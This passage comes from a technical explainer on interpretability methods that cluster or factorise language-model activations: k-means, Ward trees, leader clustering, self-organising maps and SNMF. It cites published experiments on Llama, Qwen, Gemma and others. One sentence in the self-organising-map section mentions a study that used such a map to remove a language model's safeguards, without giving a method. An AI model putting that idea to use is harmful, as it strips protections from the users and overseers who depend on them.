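| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 13.6 GB |

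K-means did at least as well as the tree on the same tokens, and it could use almost four times as many tokens with about 3 percent of the memory. The two-stage method did slightly better overall in two layers when the labels were detailed grammatical categories. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy in those categories suits a tree.

The two studies measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that bottom-up methods recover more distinct words. Parts of speech are a few dozen broad categories, so a method can get many pure clusters by dividing the common ones finely. To find distinct words, it needs a cluster for each rare word. Ward's criterion may not be the best choice for rare groups, because it minimises the same J as k-means. One alternative is average linkage, which merges the clusters with the smallest average distance between their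 members, though Dalvi and colleagues warn that it makes its own assumptions about noise and the shape of the space.

The percentages in the table are also higher than one should expect from an ordinary language model, because fine-tuning moved the upper layers towards the labels used for scoring. In layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, without such fine-tuning, 27.5 percent of the k-means clusters matched a part of speech (the alignment score), and coverage was 55.6 percent. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar alignment, 30 percent, in the original BERT with a slightly looser threshold.

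Hawasly and colleagues conclude that more data gives better clusters, and the comparison between k-means runs in the table supports this. Their evidence from Llama-2 is weaker. Removing words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times halved the data, and coverage fell from 55.6 to 28.9 percent. But some parts of speech, such as determiners, consist almost entirely of very frequent words, so removing those words would lower coverage however much data remained.

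### A tree of 2,048 clusters in Qwen

K-means can also build a tree from the top down, which avoids comparing every pair. A 2026 experiment did this with the residual stream after layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

The data came from 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Documents shorter than 512 tokens were dropped, the others were cut to 512, and the first token of each was left out, which gave nearly 25 million activations. The mean was subtracted, and each activation was scaled to length 1. K-means then divided a random sample of 1 million activations into 64 clusters, split each of these in two, and repeated the split until there were 2,048. Every activation in the full set was then assigned to the nearest of these 2,048 clusters.

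During training, this method compares each activation with 64 centroids and then with two more at each of five splits, for a total of 74. Ordinary k-means with 2,048 clusters would compare it with all 2,048 centroids on every pass. The drawback is that the method must split every cluster in two, even if the cluster has no natural division into two parts.

Some splits made sense. The 64 top-level clusters included adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical nouns and social or abstract nouns. The physical nouns then split into objects and spaces, and the social or abstract nouns into concepts and groups. Several fine clusters contained only the word "in", but in different uses: after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. Other splits were arbitrary. The verb cluster split in two, with "is", "was", "are" and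 "be" in both halves, and some branches narrowed to a single word.

Coherence was measured by how often a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could tell a real set of 20 text snippets from a decoy set. The real set contained the 20 examples closest to the centroid of a single cluster, and the decoy had one example from each of 20 other clusters. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Over 500 trials, the model was right about 97 percent of the time for the clusters. It was right about 79 percent of the time for a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, where the real set held the examples with the highest activations. Accuracy for the clusters was almost as high at the first level, which had only 64 clusters, as at the finest level.

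With 500 trials, chance can't explain a gap of 18 points, but the comparison was uneven. At the first level, each cluster had about 161,000 examples, so the top 20 were the best 0.01 percent. Each autoencoder feature had about 39, so its top 20 were roughly half of its examples and included weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. The experiment's write-up offers this as an explanation. Finer clusters don't solve the problem, because dividing the same activations among 2,048 clusters would still leave about 5,000 examples in each, and the top 20 would be the best 0.4 percent. A fairer test would draw the same fraction of examples from each cluster and each feature.

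The task is also easy to pass. If a cluster contains only the word "in", any judge can distinguish its snippets from a random mixture. The 97 percent figure is good evidence that the most central members of a cluster have something in common, but that may be just a word.

The experiment then tested whether the centroids affect the model's output. It took a prompt, replaced the activation at the last token, and let the model continue. If a is the original activation, m the mean of the dataset and c the centroid's direction with length 1, the replacement was

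$$a' = m + \lVert a-m\rVert\, c$$

The new vector has the centroid's direction and keeps the original distance from the mean. The experiment made this change only once, but later tokens could still attend to the altered position.

One prompt ended with "import java", the beginning of a line of Java code. The model normally continued with ".io.InputStream" and more imports from the java packages. Substituting the centroid of a cluster consisting mostly of the token "org" in import statements made the model continue with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", a valid ending for "org", and then import "org.junit.Test". A second prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was". Substituting the centroid of a cluster for full stops at the ends of sentences made the model produce a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

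In both examples the model behaved as if it had just read a typical member of the cluster, which shows that these two centroids can stand in for actual activations. But the intervention replaces almost everything the model has computed at the last position, including which token is there, and the activation of any single "org" token might have had the same effect. The examples therefore don't show that the model uses the cluster as a unit, or that the cluster's boundary is in the right place. The experiment also doesn't show whether the clusters would reappear with another random start or in a model with random weights.

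### Leader clustering with fixed exemplars

Leader clustering dates from the 1970s and needs only one pass through the data. The first activation becomes a leader. Each later activation joins an existing leader if one is within a set distance limit, and otherwise becomes a new leader. For the four tokens from before and a limit of 2, (4, 0) becomes a leader, (5, 1) joins it, (0, 4) becomes a second leader and (1, 5) joins that one. A limit of 1 would give four clusters, and a limit of 6 only one.

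In leader clustering, the order of the tokens can change the result. For example, suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and the distance limit is 1. If they arrive from left to right, 0 becomes a leader, 1 joins it, and 2 becomes a second leader. If 1 arrives first, it becomes the only leader and the other two join it.

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning adapts this method to the residual stream of language models. It first uses a sample of activations to set the centre and the distance limit. The centre is their average direction, scaled to the typical size of the activations' component along it. After the centring and scaling described earlier, the method measures the cosine distance between pairs in the sample. The user chooses a percentile p, and the limit is the distance that p percent of the pairs fall below, averaged over batches. For example, 1,000 activations form 499,500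 pairs, so with p = 1 about 5,000 pairs would be closer than the limit. A smaller p makes the regions tighter and more numerous.

The method then reads text in batches of 128 passages with 128 tokens each, or 16,384 activations:

1. Centre and scale every activation in the batch.
2. Compare each one with all existing exemplars, and assign it to the nearest if that exemplar is within the limit.
3. Run leader clustering on the activations that are left over, and store each new leader as an exemplar, along with the text that produced it.
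4. Update each region's member count, mean and spread.
5. Stop after a whole batch that adds no new exemplar.

Exemplars stay fixed in Rumbelow's method, which stores the mean of each region for later use but does not use it to decide which activations join. Using a running mean for that decision can produce the giant regions mentioned earlier. Suppose, in one dimension, that most activations lie near 0, the limit is 3, and a region starts at 5. With a fixed exemplar, the region never reaches below 2. With a running mean, adding an activation at 2.5 moves the center to 3.75, which brings an activation at 1 within reach. Adding that activation moves the center to 2.83, and the region then extends past 0, into the densest part of the data.

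Another advantage of fixed exemplars is that each is an actual activation from a known piece of text, whereas a mean may be a vector that the model never produces. One can also run an exemplar's text through another layer or another model and see which region its activation falls into there.

After construction the limit no longer applies, and every activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, however far away that is. The distance is worth recording, because otherwise a very unusual activation will look like an ordinary member. An activation can also move to another region if a later exemplar is closer.

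Rumbelow's figures for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show how strongly the percentile affects the number of regions:

| Percentile p | Regions | Tokens read before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 |
| 8 | 325 | 475,136 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 |

From p = 8 downwards, halving the percentile roughly quadruples the number of regions. The user controls this number indirectly through p, so neither 203 nor 20,295 can be taken as the true number of units in the layer. The level of detail at a given percentile also varies. With p = 1, layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of the model had only 5,796 regions.

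The stopping rule is fairly lenient. If tokens were independent, one batch with no new regions would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 5,500 tokens fall outside every region. At that rate, up to about 180 of the next million tokens could be too far from any exemplar. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the evidence is even weaker. Rumbelow did not tune the rule and says it does not guarantee that later text will create no new regions.

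The method still needs little compute. Building the largest dictionary in the table took 921 runs of the model on a batch of text and no training. The regions also did well on a benchmark for detecting concepts, although many of their boundaries shift when the text is processed in a different order.

### Clustering the hidden layer itself

Very few published experiments cluster the hidden activations of feed-forward layers directly. Vijayakumar's 2022 survey of research on these activations found only seven papers that qualified, and most of them trained classifiers or examined individual neurons. Shafran and colleagues also study these activations, but they factorise the activation matrix rather than assign tokens to clusters.

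Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide the most direct evidence in an appendix to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a paper on transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They asked whether the mixed uses of a single neuron fall into distinct groups. One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, fires on "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect", among other words.

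They chose 50 neurons from that layer at random and grouped each neuron's contexts into 16 clusters, using k-means with cosine similarity on the layer's hidden activations. They left out the neuron under study and the eight neurons that fire most often, so that the clusters would depend on the other neurons. For comparison, they also grouped each neuron's contexts by which transcoder features were active.

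Claude Sonnet, the judge, saw ten examples from each of two clusters of the same neuron, then assigned a new example to one of the clusters. It was right 93.3 percent of the time for k-means and 93.7 percent for an ordinary transcoder. Two transcoders from Google's public Gemma Scope collection scored 87.0 and 79.3 percent. This test is harder than telling a cluster from a random mixture, because the same neuron fires in the contexts of both clusters.

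In the second test, the judge saw what the four neurons most closely associated with a cluster respond to and had to pick the matching cluster. K-means scored 76.4 percent, the highest of all the methods, and the ordinary transcoder scored 73.1 percent. The standard errors are about 3 points each, so that difference could easily be chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result surprising and in need of further scrutiny. They had expected methods that explicitly build features from a few neurons to do better, and k-means does not build features that way.

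So simply clustering hidden activations can separate a neuron's different uses about as well as a trained transcoder can, at least in one layer of one model. The experiment does not show what would happen if one clustered all the tokens in a layer at once. Those clusters would have to cover everything the layer responds to, and frequent words could easily dominate them.

### Choosing a method

| | K-means | Ward tree | Leader clustering with fixed exemplars |
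|---|---|---|---|
| What one has to choose | Number of clusters | Where to cut the tree | Distance limit |
| Memory | Grows with the number of tokens | Grows with its square | Grows with the number of exemplars |
| What can change the result | Starting centroids | Only the data | Order of the data |
| Representative of a cluster | Mean | Mean | Actual activation |
| Typical failure | Splits common groups and misses rare ones | Handles too few tokens | Gives outliers their own regions |

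K-means is the sensible default for a first look at a layer. It handles millions of tokens, and most of the evidence suggests its clusters are at least as good as those of a Ward tree. Running it with several values of k between a few hundred and a few thousand, with around ten restarts for each, will show which clusters persist. One pass over one million hidden activations from the Llama layer discussed earlier, with 1,000 clusters, takes about 14 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

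A tree is useful when the relations between clusters matter, for example to find out whether a cluster of city names belongs to a larger cluster of place names. A machine with enough memory can build the tree directly from up to about 200,000 tokens. For larger sets, it is easier to run k-means first and then build a Ward tree from the centroids, weighting each one by the size of its cluster. The distance matrix for 5,000 centroids needs only about 200 MB. Hawasly and colleagues' two-stage method is similar.

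Leader clustering works well for data too large to store and for comparing layers or models on the same text. It is also the best of the three methods at finding rare activations, because a single distant token is enough to create a region. Many of those regions will be noise, so it helps to require a minimum number of members and to run the clustering again with the text in a different order.

There is little experience with clustering hidden feed-forward activations, but k-means with cosine similarity has worked on the contexts of individual neurons. This suggests starting with a neuron whose top examples look like a mixture, and clustering the tokens on which it fires before attempting the whole layer.

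## Self-organising maps

A self-organising map, introduced by Teuvo Kohonen in 1982, puts its clusters on a grid, usually a flat one, and trains them so that neighbouring positions hold similar activations. The grid can show that a cluster of city names is close to a cluster of countries, whereas k-means and leader clustering return only an unordered list of clusters.

Each position on the grid is a node, and each node holds a vector in activation space. A 15-by-15 map of the Llama layer discussed earlier would have 225 nodes with 14,336 numbers each. Much of the literature calls the nodes "neurons", which is confusing here because they are not part of the model under study. Training changes a node's vector but not its place on the grid.

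### One training step

The basic algorithm handles one activation at a time:

1. Give every node a starting vector, either at random or on the plane through the data's two directions of greatest variance.
2. Take an activation x and find the node whose vector is closest to it, the best-matching node.
3. Move that node and its neighbours on the grid towards x.
4. Repeat with other activations while shrinking both the size of the steps and the neighbourhood.

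The update in step 3 is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,h\,(x - w)$$

Here w is a node's vector, η is the learning rate, and h is a weight that depends on ρ, the node's distance on the grid from the best-matching node. A common choice is h = exp(−ρ²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood. *torchsom* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2025) uses this function as its main example.

Suppose the input is (4, 0), η is 0.5, and the best-matching node is at (2, 2), where h = 1. The node moves halfway to the input, to (3, 1). A neighbour at (1, 3) with h = 0.5 moves a quarter of the way, to (1.75, 2.25). The neighbour moves only because it is next to the best-matching node on the grid. A node at the other end of the grid would barely move, even if its vector were closer to (4, 0) than the neighbour's.

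The map becomes orderly because the neighbourhood shrinks during training. With σ = 3, h is 0.95 for a node one step from the winner and 0.61 for a node three steps away, so each input moves a whole area of the map. With σ = 0.5, the values for the same nodes are 0.14 and practically zero. Training therefore arranges the map as a whole first and adjusts individual nodes later.

With the formula above, a moved node is always a weighted average of its old vector and the input, so if both are nonnegative, as in a ReLU layer, the result is too. Another common choice of h, the "Mexican hat", is negative at larger distances and pushes distant nodes away from the input. With η = 0.5 and h = −0.2, a node at (0, 1) would move to (−0.4, 1.1), which no ReLU layer could produce because its first component is negative.

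### How the map differs from k-means

If h is zero for every node except the winner, the grid has no effect and the algorithm becomes online k-means, which updates one centroid at a time. If the learning rate is 1/n for a node's n-th win, the node's vector is the running average of the activations it has won.

There is also a batch version, which assigns all the activations first and then moves every node at once. Forest, Azzag and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps*, explain that it was introduced because the one-at-a-time version converges slowly and cannot run in parallel. It minimises nearly the same quantity as k-means, except that every activation also counts, with weight h, towards the nodes around its winner:

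$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} h(b_i,k)\,\lVert x_i-w_k\rVert^2$$

N is the number of activations and b_i is the best-matching node of activation x_i.

Because of the extra term, a node's vector can differ a good deal from the mean of its own tokens. Take the four tokens from the k-means example, (4, 0), (5, 1), (0, 4) and (1, 5), and two adjacent nodes that each win one of the correct pairs. K-means would put the centroids at (4.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 4.5). With h = 0.5 between the nodes, the batch update puts them at about (3.17, 1.83) and (1.83, 3.17), because each node also averages in its neighbour's tokens. In the torchsom library's linear schedule, σ ends at 1, which leaves h at 0.61 for adjacent nodes. To find what the layer adds to the residual stream for a node's tokens, one should therefore use their mean rather than the node's vector.

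The choice of software also matters at this scale. Berthier and colleagues timed their library, torchsom, against MiniSom, a popular library that updates the map one sample at a time. On 16,000 synthetic points with 300 values each and a map of 375 nodes, MiniSom took 900 seconds and torchsom took 23 on the same processor. A million hidden activations from the Llama layer contain about 3,000 times as many numbers, so MiniSom would need about a month if its running time grew in proportion.

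### What the grid adds and what it costs

The main benefit of a self-organising map is that it shows the whole layer at once. Colouring each node by its distance from its neighbours shows the boundaries between groups, and colouring it by the number of tokens assigned to it shows which parts of the map are in use. One can also overlay a single concept, for example by counting how often the names of weekdays are assigned to each node.

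Overlays can be used to compare layers. For example, the same weekday tokens might be spread over forty nodes in an early layer and concentrated on four in a later one. Only the degree of concentration is comparable, because each layer has its own map and positions in one map don't correspond to positions in another. Even two maps of the same layer can be mirror images of each other.

The main drawback is that a flat grid has to represent a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a layer has 20 clusters that are all equally far apart, which is easy in 14,336 dimensions. A node on a square grid has at most eight neighbours, counting diagonals, so most pairs of these clusters have to lie apart on the map even though they are as similar as the pairs that touch. The grid can also fold in activation space, which puts similar activations on distant nodes. A long distance on the map is therefore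 weak evidence that two groups of tokens differ.

Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion (2025) note in *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* that a three-dimensional grid can model more complex relations than a two-dimensional one, but it is harder to read and the number of nodes grows quickly. With 15 nodes along each side, the number rises from 225 in two dimensions to 3,375 in three.

Nodes at the edge cause another distortion. A corner node has only three neighbours, so fewer inputs move it than move a node in the middle. Joining opposite edges removes the problem by turning the grid into a torus (the surface of a ring). In a flat picture of the torus, though, a single group can appear in two pieces on opposite sides.

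As with k in k-means, one has to choose the number of nodes in advance. Some variants add nodes during training, and Guérin and colleagues describe another that limits the influence of outliers, which could help if some unusually long vectors remain after preparation. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) reports a map with 1.05 million nodes on a single consumer graphics card, but its data were sparse vectors of zeros and ones. A map that size for ordinary activations from the Llama layer would need 30 GB for the node vectors alone, at two bytes a number.

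### Quantisation error and topographic error

A map's nodes may describe the activations poorly, or their arrangement on the grid may be wrong. Quantisation error measures the first problem as the average distance between an activation and its best-matching node. Definitions vary, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Self-Organizing Maps for Exploration of Partially Observed Data* (2022), for example, averages squared distances.

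Quantisation error depends on the scale of the activations, so no particular value is bad without a reference point. One useful reference is the average distance from the activations to the dataset mean. If that distance is 10 and the map's error is 9.5, the 225 nodes describe the activations hardly better than a single point would. K-means with the same number of clusters gives a second reference. A very low error isn't necessarily good, since adding nodes reduces it, as with k-means. *Application of Visual Clustering Properties of Self Organizing Map* (2012) points out that a low value can be a sign of overfitting. Counting the dead nodes, which win no activations, is also useful.

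Topographic error measures how well the nodes are arranged, as the share of activations whose best-matching and second-best-matching nodes are not adjacent on the grid. It should be close to zero on a well-ordered map. If the second-best node were placed at random on a 25-by-15 grid, the error would be about 98 percent. A high value means the map's layout is unreliable, although the individual clusters may still be good.

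Two maps can have similar quantisation errors but very different topographic errors. In the benchmark with 16,000 points and 300 values, MiniSom and torchsom had quantisation errors of 5.15 and 5.14, but topographic errors of 76 and 6 percent. For most of MiniSom's points, the two best nodes were not adjacent on the map, which can't be seen from the quantisation error alone.

A low topographic error is not enough on its own, because a stiff map can achieve it without fitting the data well. Forest and colleagues show this with a chain of nodes on a flat strip of points. A straight chain has a lower topographic error but a higher quantisation error than one that winds through the strip. Berthier and colleagues' results may show the same trade-off. On 16,000 points with only four values each, torchsom reduced the topographic error from 32 to 1 percent, but its quantisation error was 0.23 compared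 with MiniSom's 0.15.

Forest and colleagues describe another measure, the class scatter index, for concept overlays. It is the number of separate patches of adjacent nodes that a label occupies, averaged over all labels. If weekdays occupy one patch in one map and nine in another, either the second map has folded or it never grouped the weekdays.

### Finding concepts on a map

*Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (d'Aquin, 2023) is the most detailed study to use this method on concepts in a network's activations. D'Aquin asked whether whole layers represent concepts that were not among the network's labels, such as "realist painter", and which layers represent them most strongly.

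D'Aquin used two networks. The first was a small text classifier that read a painter's biography and predicted whether a major museum displayed the painter's work. It had an embedding layer, a recurrent (LSTM) layer and a fully connected ReLU layer. The data covered 23,800 painters, of whom 2,416 had work in a major museum. He trained the network on those 2,416 and an equal number of others, and it was right 72.6 percent of the time on test data. The second network was ResNet18, a convolutional image model, with an extra fully connected layer. It estimated people's ages from photographs with an average error of 6.4 years.

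For each layer, d'Aquin trained one 15-by-15 map with MiniSom, using cosine distance and a Mexican hat neighbourhood. He averaged the activations of the embedding and recurrent layers over each text, so each point on those layers' maps represents a whole biography.

He then recorded how often each node won across the entire dataset, which gave a base map for the layer. For each concept, he ran only the matching examples through the same map and recorded the frequencies again. If French painters map to the same nodes in the same proportions as everyone else, the layer's map does not distinguish them.

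d'Aquin tested four measures of how well a layer represents a concept:

| Measure | What gives a high value |
|---|---|
| Inverse entropy | The concept's examples fall on few nodes |
| Maximum F-measure | One node wins most of the concept's examples and few others |
| Cosine distance | The concept's frequencies differ from the base map's |
| Relative entropy | The concept's frequencies would be surprising given the base map's |

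Relative entropy is the sum over all nodes of p · ln(p/q), where p is the share of the concept's examples that a node wins and q is its share of the whole dataset. Take a map with four nodes that each win a quarter of the dataset. A concept whose examples are also split evenly scores 0. A concept with 70 percent of its examples on one node and 10 percent on each of the others scores 0.7 · ln 2.8 + 0.3 · ln 0.4, or about 0.45.

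To choose among the measures, d'Aquin needed concepts whose location he could predict. He assumed that the categories the network was trained to tell apart would become clearer towards the output, and he wanted a measure that rose in a similar way for both categories. In the painter network, only relative entropy did, increasing from layer to layer with values between 0.039 and 0.52. In the age network, with ages divided into three groups, relative entropy again broadly behaved as he had hoped, but the other measures were also more consistent than in the painter network.

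D'Aquin then applied relative entropy to concepts that were not among the networks' training labels. "Painters from Florence" stood out in the last layer of the painter network, which might mean the network used Florence as a shortcut in its predictions. "Painters from New York City" stood out in the embedding layer, perhaps because their biographies use different words. In the age network, ethnicity scored higher than gender on average. He warns that this may come from the dataset, for instance if the ages of the ethnic groups differ.

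Small groups score high by chance, which weakens the comparison between concepts. d'Aquin included artistic movements with just over 20 painters. Twenty examples can land on at most 20 of the 225 nodes, so if the whole dataset used all nodes equally, even 20 painters picked at random would have a relative entropy of at least ln(225/20), or about 2.4. Real maps are less even, so the effect is probably smaller, but a score means little without the scores of random groups of the same size. Comparing one concept across layers is safer because the number of examples stays the same.

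None of the four measures uses the grid, either. Shuffling the nodes' positions would leave every value unchanged, and one could calculate the same measures from 225 k-means clusters. The study therefore supports comparing a concept's cluster frequencies with those of the whole dataset, but it provides little evidence about whether the arrangement of the clusters is informative. d'Aquin reports neither quantisation error nor topographic error for his maps. He also did not test whether changing activations would change the predictions, so the link between Florence and the network's decision remains a guess.

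### How little is known about transformers

d'Aquin did not test a transformer. The fully connected ReLU layers in his networks are the closest thing to a transformer's feed-forward hidden layer, but they come right before the output and produce one vector per biography or photograph. A feed-forward layer in a language model produces one for every token, and many more layers follow it.

There still seems to be no published test of whether the nodes of a self-organising map trained on feed-forward hidden activations are better or worse candidate units than k-means clusters. *Simple Self-Organizing Map with Vision Transformers* (2025) calls the combination of these maps with modern architectures "largely unexplored", and its experiments are on images. At least one study has applied a self-organising map to a language model, but its purpose was to remove the model's safeguards.

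It makes sense to use a self-organising map to display clusters found by another method. One can run k-means on the hidden activations, then train a small map on the resulting centroids. With only about a thousand centroids, the training is quick even with slow software. The k-means clusters remain the candidate units, so a badly folded map would affect only the display.

### Maps of neurons

One can also place the model's neurons on the map instead of its tokens. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, did this with a small handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. They described each neuron by its average activation for each of the ten digits, minus its average over all digits, and compared 11 ways of arranging the neurons on a plane.

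The self-organising map was the only method that split groups of neurons with similar activity into several separate regions. Krug and colleagues attribute this to the training rule, which pulls neighbouring nodes together but doesn't penalise placing similar neurons far apart. The best pictures came from using UMAP to project the data into two dimensions and then spreading the neurons out evenly, so the self-organising map would not be the first choice for a layer like this one, even for display.

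Other researchers build the grid into the network during training. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) describes an early attempt with a speech recogniser, but the features were spread over too many regions to give interpretable patterns. *Topoformer* (2025) adds a spatial layout to a transformer's attention layers. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) also include the feed-forward layers. They assigned the 784 outputs of every attention and feed-forward layer to positions on a 28-by-28 grid, and trained the model both to predict the next token and to make nearby outputs respond similarly.

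Their model developed clusters that respond selectively to verbs or nouns. Its prediction loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the same model without the grid, so on average it gave the correct next token about 10 percent less probability. The clusters are in the layers' outputs, not their hidden activations. They exist because the training rewarded them, so they are not evidence that an ordinary language model groups its neurons this way.

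## Grouping neurons that fire together

Grouping neurons instead of tokens lets researchers amplify or silence a group and see what changes. The simplest methods put each neuron in only one group. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) lets groups share neurons, and it has produced the most detailed results so far on feed-forward hidden activations.

### One group per neuron

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) clustered neurons to make models faster. They worked with T5, a family of Google models whose ReLU layers activate few neurons at once. In one fine-tuned version, 90 percent of inputs activated less than 5 percent of the neurons. If neurons that fire together are in the same group, the model can compute a few groups for each input and skip the rest.

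They formed the groups in two ways. The first runs k-means on the neurons' keys (the rows of W_K), requiring all clusters to be the same size. Neurons with similar keys should respond to similar inputs, so this method needs no text. It can fail to group neurons that have different keys but fire together because the properties they detect tend to occur together.

The other method measures co-activation directly. For each pair of neurons n and m, it multiplies their activations and adds up the products over all inputs x on which both are positive:

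$$\mathrm{co}(n,m)=\sum_{x:\;a_n(x)>0,\;a_m(x)>0} a_n(x)\,a_m(x)$$

An algorithm then divides the neurons into equal groups with strong links inside each group. Take the four-neuron matrix from the first section, where neurons 1 and 2 fire on weekdays, neuron 3 on drinks and neuron 4 on everything. The scores are:

| Pair | Co-activation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12.2 |
| 1 and 4 | 11.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 10.1 |
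| 2 and 4 | 8.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 |

The best split into two pairs is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. It groups neuron 4 with the drinks neuron and cuts neuron 4's links to both weekday neurons, though those links are nearly as strong as its link to the drinks neuron, or stronger.

Zhang and colleagues used groups of 32 neurons, which gives 128 groups in each layer of T5-Large. They also trained a small network to predict which groups an input would activate most. The models kept over 95 percent of their original performance on language-understanding tasks while using 10 to 30 percent of the feed-forward parameters, and the co-activation groups worked best.

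This is reasonable evidence that the groups reflect real patterns in how neurons fire. If 5 percent of neurons fired independently, about 81 percent of groups of 32 would contain at least one active neuron, and skipping most groups would discard many active neurons. But the models could also have kept their performance because many active neurons hardly matter for these tasks. The main results also don't show whether a group has a meaning a person could describe.

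In gated layers, each neuron has two sets of input weights, gate and up, so one has to choose which to cluster. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters the gate weights. This makes sense because a strongly negative gate score switches a neuron off almost completely, whatever its up score.

### Do the groups match tasks?

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) looked for neurons that specialise in particular kinds of text. They studied Mistral 7B, an open language model, along with an image model. For each kind of text, they compared each neuron's activity on that text with its activity on a general collection. They then removed the most specialised neurons until the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of that text had fallen by about 20 percent. On average, this meant removing 3.4 percent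 of Mistral's neurons.

Some of the effects were expected. Removing the neurons selected for PubMed Central's medical papers reduced Mistral's score on professional medicine questions to 65 percent of its original value, while its score on professional law stayed at 98 percent. Other effects are hard to explain. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent of the original, while removing the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves reduced it only to 78 percent.

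They also selected neurons in a copy of Mistral with random weights. Pairs of text types that shared many neurons in the random model tended to share many in the trained one, although training considerably changed how many they shared. Similar texts produce similar activations even in an untrained network, so overlap alone is not evidence that the model learned to reuse neurons.

Pochinkov and colleagues then grouped neurons by their input weights, as in *MoEfication*, and compared these groups with the specialised neurons. The groups matched these neurons better in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Hard groups may also match tasks poorly because each neuron can belong to only one group, even if it is useful for both biology and medicine.

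### From k-means to factorisation

SNMF removes this restriction, and it follows from k-means by changing one rule. Both methods approximate the activation matrix A, with neurons in the rows and tokens in the columns, as a product:

$$A \approx ZY$$

Z has one column for each cluster or feature, and Y has one column for each token. Both methods try to minimise the sum of the squared differences between A and ZY. For the four tokens from the k-means example, the k-means solution is

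$$\begin{pmatrix}4&5&0&1\\0&1&4&5\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}4.5&0.5\\0.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of Z are the centroids. Each column of Y has a 1 in the row for its token's cluster and zeros elsewhere. The squared differences add up to 2, the same J as before.

SNMF instead allows any nonnegative numbers in Y. Consider a fifth token on which both neurons fire strongly, with the activation (4, 4). It is equally far from both centroids, at a squared distance of 12.5, so k-means has to assign it arbitrarily or give it a third cluster. With nonnegative mixtures, it fits exactly:

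$$\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix}=0.8\begin{pmatrix}4.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}+0.8\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\4.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Rumbelow points out that listing the clusters nearest to an activation, such as A and B, does not decompose it into A plus B. The difference between clustering and factorisation grows with the number of features. If ten features can occur in any combination, k-means needs up to 1,023 clusters to represent every non-empty combination, while a factorisation needs ten columns.

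A column of Z can be read as an average activation or as a list of neurons with weights. The first reading is more natural in k-means, because each token belongs to one column. In SNMF, a token's activation can combine several columns, so it makes more sense to read each column as a group of neurons that tend to fire together. These groups can overlap.

The "semi" in the name means that only Y has to be nonnegative. Z can contain negative weights, so SNMF can handle the negative activations of a gated layer without transforming them. Because Y is nonnegative, a token can only add features. Without this constraint, features could cancel each other out, and one could mix the columns of Z in infinitely many ways and adjust Y to compensate.

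Some of that freedom remains, because the columns (5, −1) and (−1, 5) reproduce all five tokens exactly, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. A good fit alone therefore can't show that SNMF has found the units the model uses.

### The algorithm

Shafran and colleagues use the updates that Ding, Li and Jordan published in 2010. The algorithm starts with random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1 for Y and from a normal distribution for Z, and alternates between improving one matrix and the other. With Y fixed, the best Z has a direct solution:

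$$Z \leftarrow AY^{\top}(YY^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

The small constant λ prevents numerical problems when features overlap heavily. This step generalises the second step of k-means. If each column of Y contains a single 1, then AYᵀ adds up the members of each cluster and YYᵀ contains the cluster sizes, so with λ = 0 the result is the mean of each cluster.

With Z fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of Y by a positive factor:

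$$Y \leftarrow Y\odot\sqrt{\frac{[Z^{\top}A]_+ + [Z^{\top}Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^{\top}A]_- + [Z^{\top}Z]_+\,Y}}$$

Here [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the rest to zero, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The square root and the division apply to each entry separately. Since every factor is nonnegative, Y cannot become negative.

For the activation (4, 4) and the two centroids, ZᵀA is (20, 20) and ZᵀZ has 20.5 on its diagonal and 4.5 elsewhere. If both centroids start with a coefficient of 0.5, the denominator is 20.5 × 0.5 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 12.5. The first update therefore multiplies both coefficients by √(20/12.5), or about 1.26, which raises them to 0.63. The next two updates give 0.71 and 0.75, and the values approach 0.8.

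Multiplying an entry of exactly zero leaves it at zero, so starting from a k-means solution requires adding a small positive number to Y. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a k-means start needed about 1,500 iterations on average, compared with 3,300 for a random start, and led to similar scores.

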